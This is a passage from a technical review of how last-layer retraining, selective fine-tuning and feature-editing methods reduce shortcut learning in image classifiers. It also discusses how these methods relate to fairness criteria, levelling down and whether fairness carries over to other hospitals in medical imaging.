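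Le and colleagues also examined which of the encoder's output numbers, or neurons, the new last layer used. The penalty set 96% of the weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded neurons responded mainly to patches or the edges of the image, and some of the retained ones responded only to the lesion. But the last layer also kept neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and switched to the patch in images that had one. A linear layer can only change how much weight such a neuron gets, so it can't keep the response to the lesion while removing the response to the patch.

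This is evidence that the encoder mixes the two features, but it doesn't show how much the final prediction depends on patches. A last layer can combine mixed neurons so that the shortcut cancels, as with c + 5s and c − 5s. The researchers also relied on activation maps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate. A more direct test would be to add a realistic patch to an image and measure how much the model's score changes.

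### Features from earlier layers

A network may compute a core feature in an early layer and discard it in a later one because the shortcut makes it unnecessary. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, kept the encoder frozen and tried to recover such features by letting the new classifier use the outputs of every layer.

Their method begins with ordinary training on the biased data. It then joins the outputs of all the layers into one long list and fits a linear classifier to balanced data by minimising

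Σᵢ ℓ(p(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖,

where wⱼ lists the weights that connect feature j to each class. The penalty tends to remove features that contribute little. The features with the largest ‖wⱼ‖ go into a final classifier, which the researchers also fit to balanced held-out data.

They compared this with DFR and with a third method that changes the encoder slightly. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which change each number z to γz + β. The third method trained only the scales γ and shifts β on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images.

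| Dataset | DFR | Features from all layers | Scales and shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% | 69.7% | 53.6% |

Using all the layers improved the result on CelebA, but only enough to match the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported for DFR. The gain on HAM10000 was no larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds the extra features made the result worse, perhaps because ImageNet pretraining had already made the birds easy to recognise and the added features made overfitting easier.

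Most of the selected features came from late layers. These results suggest that late layers discard little, if any, useful information on the standard benchmarks. Hameed and colleagues selected more features from early layers when they used unbalanced data instead, which they attribute to strong shortcut features in those layers.

Training only the scales and shifts is similar to using small adapters, which change a few parameters throughout a network and leave the rest frozen. Its poor results don't rule out that adapters with more capacity could work. Rescaling can suppress a shortcut before the network mixes it with the core feature, but it can't separate the two afterwards. For example, if the network has combined the core feature c and the shortcut s into c + 5s, the labels still alternate along that sum after rescaling.

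### Choosing which layers to retrain

Partial fine-tuning means retraining a few layers and freezing the rest. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, studied how to choose which layers to retrain. In one experiment, they added noise to the weights of one part of a trained image network, then retrained one part at a time. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

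| Part with added noise | Retrain the first block | Retrain the last layer | Retrain the damaged part | Retrain everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 33.7% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Second block | 27.7% | 34.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Third block | 27.2% | 62.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 37.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.3% |

Retraining the last layer fixed a fault in that layer but helped little when the fault was near the input. Retraining only the damaged part always did at least as well as retraining everything, though the difference was large only for the first block.

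They also prove a version of this for two-layer networks. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input x by a matrix B, and every new input arrives as Ax, where A is invertible. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the original output, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining only the last layer may fail, since the frozen first layer may have dropped directions that matter for the transformed inputs. If instead the inputs stay the same but every correct output changes sign, reversing the signs of the last layer's weights solves the problem. Retraining only the first layer may fail in this case, because the network sets negative values to zero before they reach the last layer.

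Lee and colleagues treat a shortcut as a fault near the output. The pictures have not changed, but the network's old way of combining their features gives wrong answers for some groups. In their experiments, retraining the last layer on balanced data scored 89.9% on Waterbirds and 86.2% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% for retraining the whole network. It also did better than retraining any other block. These are probably worst-group accuracies, since the networks scored 31.7% and 27.8% before retraining. The difference between last-layer and full retraining on Waterbirds could be due to chance.

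The best layers to retrain were different when the images themselves changed. On tissue slides from different hospitals, where the lighting varied, retraining only the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the last layer and 92.3% for the whole model. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere may face both a change in the images and a shortcut, and retraining the last layer would address only the shortcut.

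If the location of the fault is unknown, the most reliable approach is to retrain each block separately and compare the results on held-out data. Lee and colleagues also tried a rule that takes less compute. For each set of weights θ with gradient g, they computed ‖g‖/‖θ‖ and gave weights with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. Across seven datasets, this did at least as well as retraining everything at a single learning rate. But on Waterbirds and CelebA it did no better than that, so it did not provide the benefit of retraining only the last layer.

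The data used for retraining also affect how many layers it is safe to unfreeze. When Jabbour and colleagues unfroze more blocks on a skewed set of X-rays, performance generally fell, because the extra layers could learn the shortcut. In balanced data, the shortcut no longer helps predict the label, but a balanced set is usually small, and a network with millions of trainable weights can memorise it.

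### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning a whole network can also damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens. Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and a head multiplies the result by v. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to their ideal value of 1, but the head is new and v starts at zero. In all the data for the new task, x₂ is zero.

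If the encoder stays frozen, v rises to 1 and the model is right for every input. If everything is trainable, b₁ and v rise together. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model fits all the training data, but b₂ never received a gradient and is still 1, so the model computes x₁ + 0.79x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. It is wrong whenever x₂ is nonzero, because the final v suits the larger b₁ but is too small for the unchanged b₂.

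The remedy is to fit the head first and then fine-tune all the layers. In the example, v is already 1 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error to correct and b₁ does not change.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real networks, using ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | New data of the same kind | Data of a different kind |
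|---|---|---|
| Fit the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Fit the last layer, then fine-tune everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to explain why full fine-tuning was less accurate than fitting only the last layer when the test data differed from the training data. Even when the researchers used those test data to decide when to stop, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for fitting the last layer. In one dataset, fitting the last layer first reduced the change in the encoder's outputs during later fine-tuning about twentyfold.

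None of the ten tests was a shortcut benchmark, and the theory assumes good pretrained features. Full fine-tuning did better than fitting only the last layer when the pretrained features were poorer or the test data closely resembled the training data. An encoder that has mixed the core feature with a shortcut has poor features, so protecting them from change would be a mistake.

The results still support refitting the last layer before unfreezing anything else, since this takes little compute and gives any later fine-tuning a better starting point. If the refit layer performs poorly, training a small nonlinear head on the frozen encoder can help show why. If the head does much better than the refit layer on new balanced data, that suggests the core feature is present but mixed with the shortcut, as in c + 5s. If the head also fails, the encoder may have lost the feature and need retraining,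 or the head may have had too little training data.

### Bias inherited from pretraining

Freezing an encoder also preserves any bias from its pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tested in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* whether fine-tuning every layer removes that bias. They pretrained one network to classify the gender of people in CelebA and three control networks to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network to detect 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images per attribute, and compared its false positive rates for women and men.

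The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), and no more biased for the other seven. Networks inherited more bias when the new attribute was strongly skewed by gender and when it was harder to recognise than gender. More data reduced the effect. The gender network and the control became about equally biased after roughly 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

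Changing the fine-tuning data removed much of the remaining bias. In one test set, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A network pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned on data with the same skew had a false positive rate 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the share of women in the fine-tuning data to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points and left the AUROC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUROC was 0.85. When the researchers instead reweighted the existing images to imitate a 40% share, the gap was 17 points.

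A year earlier, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* had concluded more pessimistically that inherited bias can survive even when the new data is unbiased. Wang and Russakovsky think the conclusions differ because the earlier work froze some layers. They also describe the biases it studied as similar to backdoors, which are signals planted in training data to trigger a particular answer. They didn't freeze any layers themselves, so they haven't shown that freezing explains the difference.

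Both studies agree that a network can inherit bias. The more pessimistic one is closer to the conditions of a last-layer refit, where the encoder is frozen and the balanced set is often small. But a balanced refit can still ignore gender if the encoder represents it separately from the core feature. If the encoder mixes gender with the core feature, changing the encoder with corrected data is more promising, though the results for bags under the eyes suggest that this can take thousands of images.

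### Retraining selected weights

A layer may contain some weights that support the diagnosis and others that mainly carry the sensitive attribute. Xue, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *BMFT*, tried to retrain only the weights that contribute to bias. They measured bias as the difference between the groups' average predictions for people with the same label. They then computed two scores for every weight on a balanced set. One measures how sensitive the bias is to that weight, and the other how sensitive the ordinary loss is, both based on squared gradients. The method selects the half of the weights with the highest ratio

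(importance for bias) / (importance for the loss).

The method fine-tunes selected encoder weights to reduce bias, then resets the last layer to zero and refits it with a loss that also penalises bias.

In the original results, the method detected melanoma with an AUROC of 0.876 on Atlas, a collection of skin images, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 0.655, and refitting the last layer gave 0.589. A random selection of weights gave 0.629, which suggests that the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

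However, this advantage disappeared in a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study. They tested the same method on Atlas with a different split of the training data and repeated the experiment five times. The method's AUROC was 0.787, against 0.788 for fine-tuning the whole model on balanced data and 0.774 for refitting the last layer.

Their own method, SWiFT, doesn't divide the weights into trainable and frozen ones. It multiplies each weight's gradient by a number between 0 and 1,

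M = |tanh(importance for bias / importance for the loss)|,

after putting the two scores on comparable scales. A weight that matters much more for bias than for the diagnosis can change at almost full speed, while one that matters mainly for the diagnosis hardly changes. SWiFT also resets only the last-layer weights with an above-average M.

SWiFT did no better than the alternatives at detecting melanoma on Atlas, with an AUROC of 0.789, but it had an advantage when the sensitive attribute was skin tone. On Fitzpatrick-17k, which has a wide range of skin tones, its AUROC was 0.668, compared with 0.571 for refitting the last layer and 0.587 for fine-tuning the whole network with balanced data and a penalty on bias. SWiFT also had the smallest difference in error rates between light and dark skin. This is better evidence for selecting weights, because the comparison with full fine-tuning used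 similar data and a similar loss. But an AUROC of 0.668 is still poor for diagnosing cancer, and the balanced set contained about 3,600 images, many more than DFR used on Waterbirds.

### Muting shortcut features

A 2026 method leaves both the encoder and the last layer unchanged and edits the numbers that pass between them. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the same observation as Le and colleagues, that individual neurons often respond to both the core feature and the shortcut. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the encoder's output as a longer list h, most of whose entries are near zero, and then reconstructs the original output from it. It learns by minimising the average over images of

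‖e(x) − ê(x)‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|,

where ê(x) is the reconstruction. The hope is that each entry of h will stand for a single concept, such as a coloured patch, even though the encoder's own neurons don't.

The researchers then use a small labelled set to measure how strongly each entry correlates with the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1% of entries with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the encoder's output from the rest, and feed it to the original last layer. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method and DFR with 25 or 200 labelled images per group. In the skin images, the shortcut is again coloured patches.

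| Data and network | No correction | DFR, 25 labels | Muting, 25 labels | DFR, 200 labels | Muting, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Skin images, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

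Muting most clearly outperforms DFR when labels are scarce and the network is ResNet-50. On the skin images, DFR with 25 labels per group did worse than no correction, probably because it had to fit 2,048 weights to 100 images. Muting uses the labels only to choose which entries to remove, which takes much less data. With 200 labels per group, the two methods were about equal on ResNet-50, and DFR was ahead on AlexNet, a much older network.

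Muting can also work without examples from every group. With labels only for benign skin images, with and without patches, it reached 74.3% on ResNet-50 from 25 images per group. This would help in medicine, where the missing group is often the hardest to find. The tests used only 100 images per group, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. They also didn't include a sensitive attribute. Signs of sex or race that are spread across an image may be harder for an autoencoder to isolate than a distinct object like a coloured patch.

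Ahsan and colleagues also report a case where training a whole network on balanced data clearly beat both methods. On Waterbirds with AlexNet and 200 labels per group, its worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 57.0% for DFR and 50.3% for muting. With ResNet-50 the order was reversed, with 76.2% for the whole network and 83.4% for DFR. The most likely reason is that AlexNet's features were too poor to be worth freezing, while ResNet-50's were better than a network could learn from 800 images.

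## Whether removing the shortcut makes the model fair

A model that ignores a patient's sex can still make more mistakes about women than about men. Whether that makes it unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and the common definitions conflict. Most experiments on last-layer retraining report worst-group accuracy, which differs from all of them.

### Fairness criteria

Let ŷ be the model's yes-or-no answer, y the correct label and a the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1. Three criteria are especially common:

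- Demographic parity requires positive answers to be equally frequent for both values of the attribute: P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1).
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 1).
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, and a model has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for both. It satisfies equalised odds. But it flags 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the older patients and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the younger ones, so it fails demographic parity by 16 points. For any model that satisfies equalised odds, this gap is

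(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates),

where a base rate is the share of people who really are positive. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model is useless. A positive answer also means different things for the two ages. Of every 34 older patients the model flags, 27 have the disease (79%), compared with 9 of every 18 younger ones (50%).

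Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity here, because it would flag 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones. If a model ranks patients perfectly but has to flag 20% of each age group, it misses a third of the older patients with the disease and raises false alarms for 11% of the healthy younger ones. That makes it wrong about 10% of the patients in each group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, quote a theorem that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. That difference is 20 points here, so no model that satisfies demographic parity can have a lower total.

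Worst-group accuracy is closer to equalised odds. With two labels and two values of the attribute, the accuracies of the four groups are the two true positive rates and the two true negative rates. Equalised odds requires the two rates in each pair to be equal, while worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. If the lowest is 88.3%, as with DFR on CelebA, all four lie between 88.3% and 100%, so neither pair can differ by more than 11.7 points. But meeting the fairness criteria doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy. A model that answers by tossing a coin satisfies all three criteria and has a worst-group accuracy of 50%.

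### Adding a fairness penalty to the last layer

DFR gives every group equal weight, but nothing in its loss function asks for equal error rates. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, added a term that does. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze the encoder, and fitted a new last layer to balanced data by minimising

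L + α(D_FP + D_FN).

L is the usual loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. D_FP measures the difference in false positives between men and women:

D_FP = | average of pᵢ(1 − yᵢ) over men − average of pᵢ(1 − yᵢ) over women |.

D_FN does the same for false negatives, with (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ in place of pᵢ(1 − yᵢ). The formulas use the predicted probability pᵢ because a yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient. They also average over all men and all women, not just those with the relevant label. In balanced data this only halves the differences, but in unbalanced data the penalty can be zero even when the error rates differ.

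The table shows their results for blond hair in CelebA. The gap is the difference between men and women in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger, in percentage points.

| What the researchers trained | Gap, training images | Gap, test images | Weighted accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3% |
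| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced data, with penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

The penalty failed on the whole network because the network classified every training image correctly. Its error rates were zero for both sexes, so the penalty was close to zero and barely affected the weights. Group DRO has the same weakness. Held-out data don't necessarily help if the whole network remains trainable. Mao and colleagues report that Cherepanova and colleagues tried using held-out data in 2021, and their networks overfitted those data too.

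With the encoder frozen and the data balanced, adding the penalty roughly halved the test gap and lowered weighted accuracy by 1.6 points. The researchers chose their settings to maximise accuracy minus the gap, which weights the two equally, so someone with different priorities would choose a different α. On UTKFace, where the task was to tell whether a person was over 35, the same method left a gap of 2.6 points between men and women. Applying the penalty to the whole network left a gap of 14.1 points, with accuracy 2.3 points higher.

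The CelebA gaps could probably be reduced further. Of the 1,569 blond men in Mao and colleagues' balanced set, 1,387 came from the images used to train the encoder. When Mao and colleagues optimised for worst-group accuracy instead of equalised odds, they reached 80.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues got 80.7% with reused training data and 88.3% with held-out data. Mao and colleagues used a smaller network, which may explain part of the difference.

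Retraining any single block except the input layer on balanced data, with the penalty applied, avoided the overfitting. Retraining the first block after the input layer usually gave the best results. The benefit seems to come from limiting how much of the network can change, and the last layer takes the least compute to retrain.

### Removing the attribute from the features

Another approach is to change what the last layer receives. If the encoder's outputs have the same distribution for men and women, every last layer that uses only those outputs will satisfy demographic parity. A linear last layer comes close with less. Its average score for women is w · μ_women + b, where μ_women is the average of e(x) over women, so the difference between the average scores is

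w · (μ_women − μ_men).

This is small if the weights are small or the two averages are close together.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, turn this observation into a guarantee. Their method trains an encoder and sorts its output numbers into two sets, a "Fair Space" that the last layer uses and a "Sensitive Space" that it doesn't. A number goes into the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same label than among people with the same attribute. Another part of the loss pushes information about the attribute out of the first set and into the second. They prove that

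difference in average scores ≤ (√2 / p_min) · B · √(K d) · √H.

Here p_min is the smallest attribute group's share of the data, B is the largest weight in the last layer, K is the number of classes, and d is the size of the Fair Space. H measures the dependence between the Fair Space and the attribute, and is zero when the groups have the same average features.

The guarantee applies only to average scores, so decisions can still differ between groups. If three women score −1, −1 and 2 and three men score 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a threshold of zero selects one woman and two men. The bound is also loose for small groups. If the smallest group makes up 5% of the data, the bound's first factor alone is 28.

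In the main image experiment, models predicted whether annotators had labelled a CelebA face "attractive". Ordinary training gave a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points between men and women, and FairSplit reduced it to 18.3. The difference in true positive rates fell from 36.8 points to 2.6. Average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives, fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. The researchers had accepted a loss of about this size in advance, because they picked the smallest parity gap among settings that kept at least 95% of the original average precision.

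The labels themselves differ by 40 points between men and women, so ordinary training exaggerated the difference by 12.8 points. Removing the exaggeration need not reduce accuracy, and one competing method lowered the gap to 45.9 points with slightly better average precision. Lowering the gap below 40 points, however, forces the model to make errors. By a more general version of the theorem above, a model with a parity gap of 18.3 points must have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 21.7 points. In a controlled experiment, the loss in average precision grew from 0.9 to 6.7 points as the researchers raised the difference in base rates from 5 to 45 points.

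FairSplit can also work with a frozen encoder, by training a small projection on top of it. The researchers learned a Fair Space for detecting high cheekbones from the features of CLIP, a large pretrained network, then fitted a new last layer to predict whether a person was young or old. The parity gap was 9.1 points instead of 21.4, even though the last layer was fitted without gender labels. This may not hold for less closely related tasks. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) reports that supposedly fair features can produce a larger parity gap than uncorrected ones when the new label is only weakly correlated with the one used in training. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, warn that fitting a last layer to a new task can bring unfairness back even if the original model met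 a fairness constraint.

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pretrained transformer frozen and adds small trainable adapters to each layer. One set of adapters learns the task and another learns the sensitive attribute. The method adds random noise to the second set's output, joins it to the first set's output and passes both to the classifier. It also penalises the demographic parity gap directly. In smile detection, the gap between men and women fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points and accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.1%.

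The parity penalty accounted for most of this reduction. With a single set of adapters and no noise, it reduced the gap to 11.1 points. When the task was to detect a big nose and the attribute was age, the penalty alone gave a slightly smaller parity gap than the full method and a much smaller difference in true positive rates (11.6 points against 17.3), though accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The noise hides the attribute without deleting it. A probe given one noisy copy of the classifier's input identified gender 52% of the time, but this rose to 92.5% when Tang and colleagues averaged 50 copies. Because the method adds fresh noise for every prediction, the same photograph can get different answers, which would be hard to defend in a decision about a person.

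Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, gave the classifier an artificial shortcut that they could later remove. During training, they added a list of zeros or ones to each image's features to indicate the person's gender. At test time, they added the same neutral values to every image's features. The simplest version reduced their measure of gender bias from 40.8% to 10.1% when predicting blond hair, but only from 26.2% to 24.1% when predicting "attractive". The network had hardly used the artificial signal to predict "attractive": switching the signal between "male" and "female" changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.01, compared with 0.26 for blond hair.

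### When removing the attribute does harm

Parikh and colleagues tested what happens when removal nearly succeeds, using five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They widened the differences in base rates by deleting half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. On a Dutch dataset, making the features nearly independent of the attribute reduced the demographic parity gap from 30 points to 1, but the equalised odds gap grew from 5 points to 31 and the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Equal selection rates also forced unequal error rates in the example with older and younger patients.

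A weaker condition requires the features to have the same distribution only among people with the same label. This leads to equalised odds instead of demographic parity. On the Dutch data, it reduced the equalised odds gap to 3 points and left the AUROC at 0.89.

The harm was less clear on X-rays. For fluid in the lungs, full removal halved the equalised odds gap between men and women, from 10 points to 5, and lowered the AUROC by only 0.01. But the difference between the sexes in the share of positive answers that were correct rose from 8 points to 16. A doctor who reads "positive" as the same risk for every patient would be more wrong than before. The removal was also less complete than on the Dutch data, since a probe could still identify sex with an AUROC of 0.62.

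In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that removing information about an attribute makes sense only when its correlation with the labels will weaken or disappear where the model is used. An ideal model with unlimited data encodes the attribute only if it helps to predict the training labels. If the test data follow the same distribution, the attribute also helps to predict the test labels, so removing it makes the predictions worse. Real networks also pick up information about the attribute that they don't need, and removing that may do no harm. This would explain why the weaker condition hardly reduced the AUROC in most of the experiments by Parikh and colleagues.

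### Unfairness with other causes

Wrong labels can make a model unfair even if it has no shortcut. Suppose doctors overlooked a disease in 20% of the women who had it and recorded those women as healthy. A model that reproduces these labels exactly has a worst-group accuracy of 100% and satisfies equalised odds, yet it misses 20% of the real cases among women. A balanced refit trains the new last layer on the same wrong labels, and no measure computed from those labels can reveal the error. CelebA's "attractive" label is an extreme real example because it records only annotators' opinions. A model that matches it perfectly reproduces any difference in the standards they applied to men and women.

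The correction can fail when one group has too little data. In a dataset of American communities, one of the groups that Parikh and colleagues needed to align had fewer than 80 examples. Aligning the features within each label increased the equalised odds gap on that dataset from 20 points to 28, although it reduced the gap on the other four tabular datasets.

A model sometimes ranks one group's images less accurately than another's. Lotfinia and colleagues found that, with seven of nine encoders, the AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women than for men at a Spanish hospital. They don't identify the cause. Changing the decision threshold can't close such a gap, and a new last layer can do so only if the encoder's features contain the information needed to rank the disadvantaged group's images more accurately.

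A shared threshold can also produce unequal error rates even when a model ranks patients equally well within every group, for example because one group has more disease. Among patients under 40 at the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR, the typical classifier in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues detected 70% of findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients. It also raised more false alarms for White patients, with 28 per 100 scans without the finding, compared with 13 for Hispanic or Latino patients.

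Racially balanced pretraining didn't remove these differences. The median racial gap in false positive rates within hospitals was 9.6 points for encoders pretrained on racially balanced X-rays, 8.9 for those pretrained on the natural mix and 9.3 for an encoder with random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining, although they didn't test separate thresholds. These could bring the error rates closer together, but the hospital would need to know each patient's race, and two patients with the same score could get different results.

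Cherepanova and colleagues, cited by Mao and colleagues, found that fitting a large network to a fairness criterion for one attribute can make it less fair for another. A model can also have equal error rates across each attribute and still be unfair to people with certain combinations of attributes. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If a model misclassifies 40% of the Black women and 40% of the White men but nobody else, its error rate is 20% for women, men, Black people and White people.

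Including the combinations in training helps only partly. Shkabrii and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend, with four groups defined by gender and age. The smallest group made up 5% of the data. FairSplit reduced the largest parity gap between these groups from 35.2 points to 16.8, but the largest difference in true positive rates fell only from 24.9 to 23.8.

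### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together) and six training methods, including ordinary training, Group DRO and adversarial removal of the attribute. They measured unfairness as the difference in the rate of missed disease between two groups, then tested the same networks on X-rays from five other collections.

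Corrections worked well on new patients from the original hospital. The ordinary network's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Accuracy at the first hospital predicted accuracy elsewhere well, but fairness there often didn't predict fairness elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups at the first hospital and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung, the gaps between White men and Black women had a correlation of −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had a positive correlation below 0.5.

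Moving a model to a new hospital can affect one group more than another. One network trained on CheXpert, a California dataset, wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. When Yang and colleagues tested it on the Boston data, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

The researchers then looked for a way to choose a network using only data from the first hospital. Networks whose features contained the least information about the attribute had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than networks with the smallest gap at the first hospital. Adversarial removal was the training method that transferred best. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, some of which are below 10⁻⁹⁰. The test they used can't produce values that small from only 42 settings, so the researchers probably counted 1,000 random resamples of those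 settings as separate observations.

Parikh and colleagues (2026) prove that if only the base rates change, a model that satisfies equalised odds because its features are aligned within each label will still satisfy it, but a model that satisfies demographic parity may stop doing so. In their experiment, changing the base rates raised one model's demographic parity gap from 2 to 19 points, while the other model's equalised odds gap stayed between 3 and 5. Hospitals also differ in their equipment, patients and labelling, which this result doesn't cover. The 2025 review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* lists fairness across different data distributions as a fundamental challenge.

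Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create a false impression of unfairness. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients of all their hospitals, AUROCs differed significantly by race in 40 of 117 classifiers, but no classifier showed a significant difference within a single hospital. The racial mix varied between hospitals, so some of the apparent racial differences were probably differences between hospitals.

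Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, so their experiments don't test whether the fairness of a balanced last layer carries over to other datasets. There is no obvious reason to expect it to do better, since the refit corrects the skew in one dataset.

### Levelling down

The easiest way to make two error rates equal is often to raise the lower one. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women. If a correction reduces the rate for men to 80%, the model satisfies equal opportunity, but it misses ten more of every hundred cancers in men, and no woman is better off. Philosophers and fairness researchers call this levelling down. Jones and colleagues think it is probably unacceptable in medical diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates can reduce performance for every group.

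Accepting some loss for the better-served group is defensible. Jobs and loans are limited, so an unqualified man who gets a job may take it from a qualified woman, and removing his advantage then helps her. Even in medicine, false alarms in one group use up appointments that other patients need. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from a shortcut that would have failed at another hospital anyway. And some people hold that a public institution shouldn't serve one group worse than another, even if equality benefits nobody directly.

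The last argument seems weak when the service is detecting cancer, because a missed tumour is a serious harm to accept for equality that helps no patient. The other arguments justify a trade-off in which one group loses and another gains, which isn't levelling down in the strict sense. The retrained model for skin images involved such a trade-off, finding more cancers but raising more false alarms. The last layer that Mao and colleagues trained for the worst group did too. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 39.3% for the penalised whole network, but its weighted accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

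The gap between groups can shrink because one group gains accuracy while the other loses it, or because the better-served group gets worse and neither gains (levelling down). Researchers therefore need to report each group's error rates before and after a correction. Worst-group accuracy avoids part of this problem, because making a better-served group worse never raises it. However, it can still rise slightly while that group loses a lot of accuracy.

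### The case for retraining only the last layer

Because no single definition of fairness suits every use, it helps that a last layer can be refitted in minutes. A hospital can fit several, for example one for worst-group accuracy and one for equalised odds, and compare the drawbacks of each for its own patients. Retraining the whole network would require another full training run for each comparison. If fairness doesn't carry over from one hospital to the next, each hospital could also fit its own last layer to local data while sharing the same encoder.

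Retraining the last layers doesn't require the original training data. A developer can start from an encoder whose training images are private, as long as its weights are public and there are enough labelled local examples. Lotfinia and colleagues used a single procedure to fit hundreds of classifiers to the frozen features of 36 encoders. Methods that retrain the whole network can use public weights too, but they need more data to avoid overfitting.

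A linear last layer is also easy to inspect. Among people with the same label, the difference between the average scores of women and men is

Σⱼ wⱼ (μⱼ,women − μⱼ,men),

where μⱼ is the average of the encoder's j-th number. Each term gives the contribution of one number, so an auditor can list the largest ones and see how a refit changed them. In the earlier two-number example, the whole difference between blond women and blond men would appear in the term for a woman's face. In a real encoder each number can mix several features, so the sum shows where a difference enters the score but not what it represents in the image.

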